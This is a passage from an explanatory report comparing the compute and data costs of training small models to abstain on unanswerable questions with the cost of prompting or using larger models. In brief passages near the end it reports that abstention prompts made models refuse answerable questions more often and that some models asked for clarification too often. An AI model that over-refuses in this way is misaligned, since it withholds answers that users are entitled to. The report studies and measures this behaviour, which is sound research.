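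Savkin and colleagues trained each OCC-RAG model on about 9 billion tokens. The 1.7B model took 28 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 224 GPU-hours. The Qwen Team pretrained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training OCC-RAG-0.6B | 6 × 0.6 billion × 9 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Mid-training OCC-RAG-1.7B | 6 × 1.7 billion × 9 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ |
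| Pretraining Qwen3-1.7B | 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining Qwen3-32B | 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

Mid-training OCC-RAG-1.7B therefore took about 1/75,000 of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-32B, but that figure leaves out the pretraining of Qwen3-1.7B, which OCC-RAG depends on and which took 4,000 times as much compute as the mid-training. Building the 32B model from scratch would take about 19 times as much compute as building OCC-RAG-1.7B from scratch, almost entirely because it has more parameters.

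A developer who downloads open weights doesn't pay to pretrain either the small model or the larger one. They can pay once for data and fine-tuning to improve the small model, or pay more for every answer from the larger one. A developer who downloads OCC-RAG doesn't pay for the fine-tuning either.

### Larger models as teachers

Generating OCC-RAG's training data probably took more compute than the training itself. Qwen3.5-27B wrote a reasoning trace for every example, and the finished dataset contains about 8 billion tokens. Reading the passages and writing the traces took roughly 2 × 27 billion parameters × 8 billion tokens, or 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, almost five times the compute used to mid-train the 1.7B model. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out discarded traces and the questions gpt-oss-120B wrote, or lower if the software reused passages it had already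 processed.

Other small models were also trained on data that larger models helped produce. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning traces for the table-reading models, and Qwen3-32B removed the evidence from many of Zhang and colleagues' passages. *Abstain-R1* criticises one alternative method for needing a strong external model to write reasoning traces, but it used DeepSeek-V3 to write the 4,600 examples for its own SFT stage. Even the small Qwen3 base models learned partly from other models, because the Qwen Team used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

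A good teacher doesn't have to be the largest model available. Savkin and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-27B because its students did best on a development set. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which studies distillation during pretraining, found in one experiment that a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one. Training a small model is cheap partly because someone has already built a more capable model to teach it, but many students can share that teacher's cost.

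### Running cost

An average example in OCC-RAG's dataset, including the passages, has about 2,500 tokens. Processing it takes about 8.5 × 10¹² operations with OCC-RAG-1.7B and about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ with Qwen3-32B, or 19 times as many. After about 600,000 answers, the smaller model has saved as much computation as its mid-training used. If the computation for the reasoning traces is included, this takes about 3.5 million answers. A hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day would need more than nine years to reach 3.5 million, while a search service that answers a million a day would need less than four days.

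This assumes that the small model is an adequate replacement, which OCC-RAG-1.7B was on refusal but not on multi-hop questions. Qwen3-8B, a cheaper alternative, did better than OCC-RAG on both but worse on counterfactual passages. Compared with using Qwen3-8B, OCC-RAG would have to produce about 17 million answers to recover the cost of its traces and training.

The number of training operations is also only a rough guide to cost. The 0.6B version of OCC-RAG needed 35% as many operations as the 1.7B version but 61% as many GPU-hours (136 compared with 224), because small models often use a GPU less efficiently.

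A larger model can also need less computation than its total parameter count suggests. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the Qwen Team reports that its models of this type can perform about as well as ordinary ones while using a fifth as many active parameters. On the Minecraft benchmark, Thakur and colleagues tested Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token. With thinking off, it abstained on 80.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.4% of the answerable ones, for a Youden's J of 76. The ordinary Gemma 4 31B had a J of 79 but needs about eight times as many operations per token.

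By comparison, Trust-Align's 3B model had a J of only 33, and running it takes about three-quarters as many operations as running Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Gemma's score may have been helped by its being the benchmark's automatic judge. It also needs a server with enough memory for all 26 billion parameters. Still, the trained model's saving in operations looks small given how much worse it performed.

Using more active parameters doesn't always make a model much better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 50 times as many operations per token as the 8B version, yet Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had a limited effect on both abstention and response accuracy. Extra size can also add little after targeted training. In Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's table-reading study, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters more than doubled the computation needed to run the trained Qwen model but raised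 its faithfulness by only 0.03.

### How much data a change in behaviour takes

Most training runs in this field are far smaller than OCC-RAG's. Training an 8B model for three epochs on 1,000 examples of 2,500 tokens each takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the trained model could replace a 70B one, it would save that much computation after about 1,200 answers. RL takes several times more computation per example because the model writes a group of responses to each prompt.

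At this scale, people's time can cost more than the compute. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to detect ambiguous questions and ask the user what they mean. For example, if a conversation has mentioned two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", the model should ask which one. This is related to abstention, but the model asks for more information instead of declining to answer.

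The dataset includes questions that only look ambiguous, such as one about "this division" after the user has said which division they work in. Mistral-Large-3, a model with 675 billion parameters, often produced clear questions when asked for ambiguous ones, so human annotators had to review every question it generated. These mistakes served as difficult examples of clear questions, and removing them from the training data sharply reduced accuracy on borderline cases.

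The next table shows how much data different studies used and what they gained.

| Study | Training data | Model size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal | 540 cases | 3B | Made none of 40 impossible stock forecasts |
| *From Evidence to Judgment* | About 900 examples | 7B | Refusal F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.91 with a long prompt |
| Yin | 1,063 examples, then a short RL run | 14B | Correct refusal under pressure rose from 25% to 100% |
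| Sadasivan | 1,085 examples | 0.6B | No real gain |
| He and colleagues | 3,509 examples | 3B | 96.6% accuracy at detecting ambiguity |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 4,000 questions, RL | 8B | Strict paired accuracy rose from 33% to 64% |
| *Abstain-R1* | 4,600 examples, then RL on a set of 50,000 pairs | 3B | Correct abstention rose from 9% to 68% |
| Savkin and colleagues | 3.25 million examples | 0.6B and 1.7B | Refusal level with a 32B model, but weaker multi-hop answers |

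The studies used different tests, so the table can't show how much a given increase in data helps. It suggests that about a thousand well-chosen examples can greatly change when a model abstains, although the failure in Sadasivan's study shows that the number of examples alone doesn't guarantee this. OCC-RAG's millions of examples mostly taught it to find and combine facts, since only 1.3% were unanswerable.

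Short examples also keep the compute for targeted training low. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes training a 3B model with LoRA in 400 update steps, on contexts of no more than 1,400 characters. A 300-page contract is hundreds of times longer, and the compute needed for each training example grows at least in proportion to its length.

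### Prompting as the cheapest alternative

A developer can often get part of the same benefit by changing the prompt. For example, Yin's untrained baseline caught 75–85% of flawed claims when the prompt asked it to evaluate them. *Abstain-R1* compares prompting, training and model size on the same questions. Its benchmark combines reading comprehension with mathematics, world knowledge and other subjects, so it only partly tests source fidelity.

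The prompted versions in this table saw five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstains | Unanswerable: abstains | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 34.6 |
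| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT on more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 54.3 |
| Abstain-R1 (3B, SFT then RL) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples in prompt | 58.8% | 12.5% | 45.9% | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 51.2 |

Five examples in the prompt raised the 3B model's J by 45 points, slightly more than SFT on 4,600 examples did. SFT produced more correct answers than prompting, and adding RL improved both measures. Prompting therefore achieved most of the improvement in selective abstention without any training.

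*Abstain-R1* emphasises that its 3B model abstained on more unanswerable questions than the 32B model given examples. But the difference was only two points, and the 3B model also abstained wrongly more often and had a correct-answer rate 14 points lower. A developer who can afford more than ten times the running cost would get better results from the 32B model, without any training.

He and colleagues report a clearer advantage from training on a task grounded in conversations and documents. Their 3B model was more accurate than seven prompted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompted models tended to ask for clarification too often or too rarely. However, the test used the same labelling conventions as the training data. For instance, the one-word question "Price?" counts as clear, on the assumption that the user wants the price of every option under discussion. The trained model had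 seen thousands of examples that followed these conventions, so part of its advantage may come from knowing the annotators' rules.

Prompts can also make a model too cautious. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models on questions about physical surroundings. In one setting, telling models to abstain when necessary raised their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues found that including negative examples in the prompt made a 1.5B model abstain more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't.

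Long prompts add computation to every answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Qwen2.5-7B refused much more accurately with a 40-word prompt after training than with a 1,965-word prompt before training. The shorter prompt saves about 2,600 tokens per question, roughly the length of an OCC-RAG example. The actual saving may be smaller, because a server can process a fixed set of instructions once and reuse the result.

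*LoRA Fine-Tuning Qwen3 4B for RAG*, by the developer choeyunbeom, describes a small training run that went wrong. The run took 6.8 hours on an Apple computer and used 1,997 examples written by the same 4B model. Some of the system's instructions had leaked into the example answers, so the trained model repeated those instructions before answering. Its responses averaged 1,614 words and covered fewer of the expected key terms than those of the untrained model, which averaged 177 words with about 350 tokens of examples in its prompt. Because the training data was contaminated and the test had only 15 questions, the experiment doesn't show that prompting is generally better. It does illustrate why any estimate of the work involved in training has to include checking the data and testing the finished model under realistic conditions.

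Sometimes a developer can switch to a different small model instead of training one or using a larger one. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and runs on a local device. Given the relevant passages, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was about as faithful to them as a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, while Gemma 3n made unsupported or contradictory statements about twice as often as Gemma 4. Switching between the two Gemma models made much more difference than changing their prompts. The test did not measure abstention, but it suggests comparing several small models before paying to train one.

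### When a larger model is worth the money

A larger model is often the better purchase when there are few questions to answer. The hospital in the earlier example would need years to recover the cost of a project like OCC-RAG, and even a much smaller project needs someone to prepare the data and test the result. Using a larger model with a good prompt avoids most of that work.

Varied tasks also favour a larger model. A specialised model saves money only on the work it does well. Trust-Align's 3B model, for example, attempted fewer than half of the answerable Minecraft questions. A developer with many kinds of documents would need training examples for each kind, or at least tests showing that the behaviour transfers.

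For hard questions that require several steps, the larger model's better reading may be worth its running cost. A small checker such as RoBERTa-large can reduce that cost by screening out unanswerable questions, since it needs only about 1% as many operations per token as a 32B model. But when the checker wrongly rejects a question, the user loses an answer that the larger model might have given.

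Training costs more when a developer replaces models frequently, because an adapter trained for one base model generally won't work on its successor. The developer can reuse the dataset but has to repeat the training and testing, possibly several times, since Aggarwal's copies varied so much between runs. Replacing models can still be worthwhile. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen3 base models perform about as well on general tests as Qwen2.5 models around twice their size. A developer who expects to switch to each new generation may therefore do better to keep a good set of test questions and an easily adapted prompt, and train only if the new model still fails.
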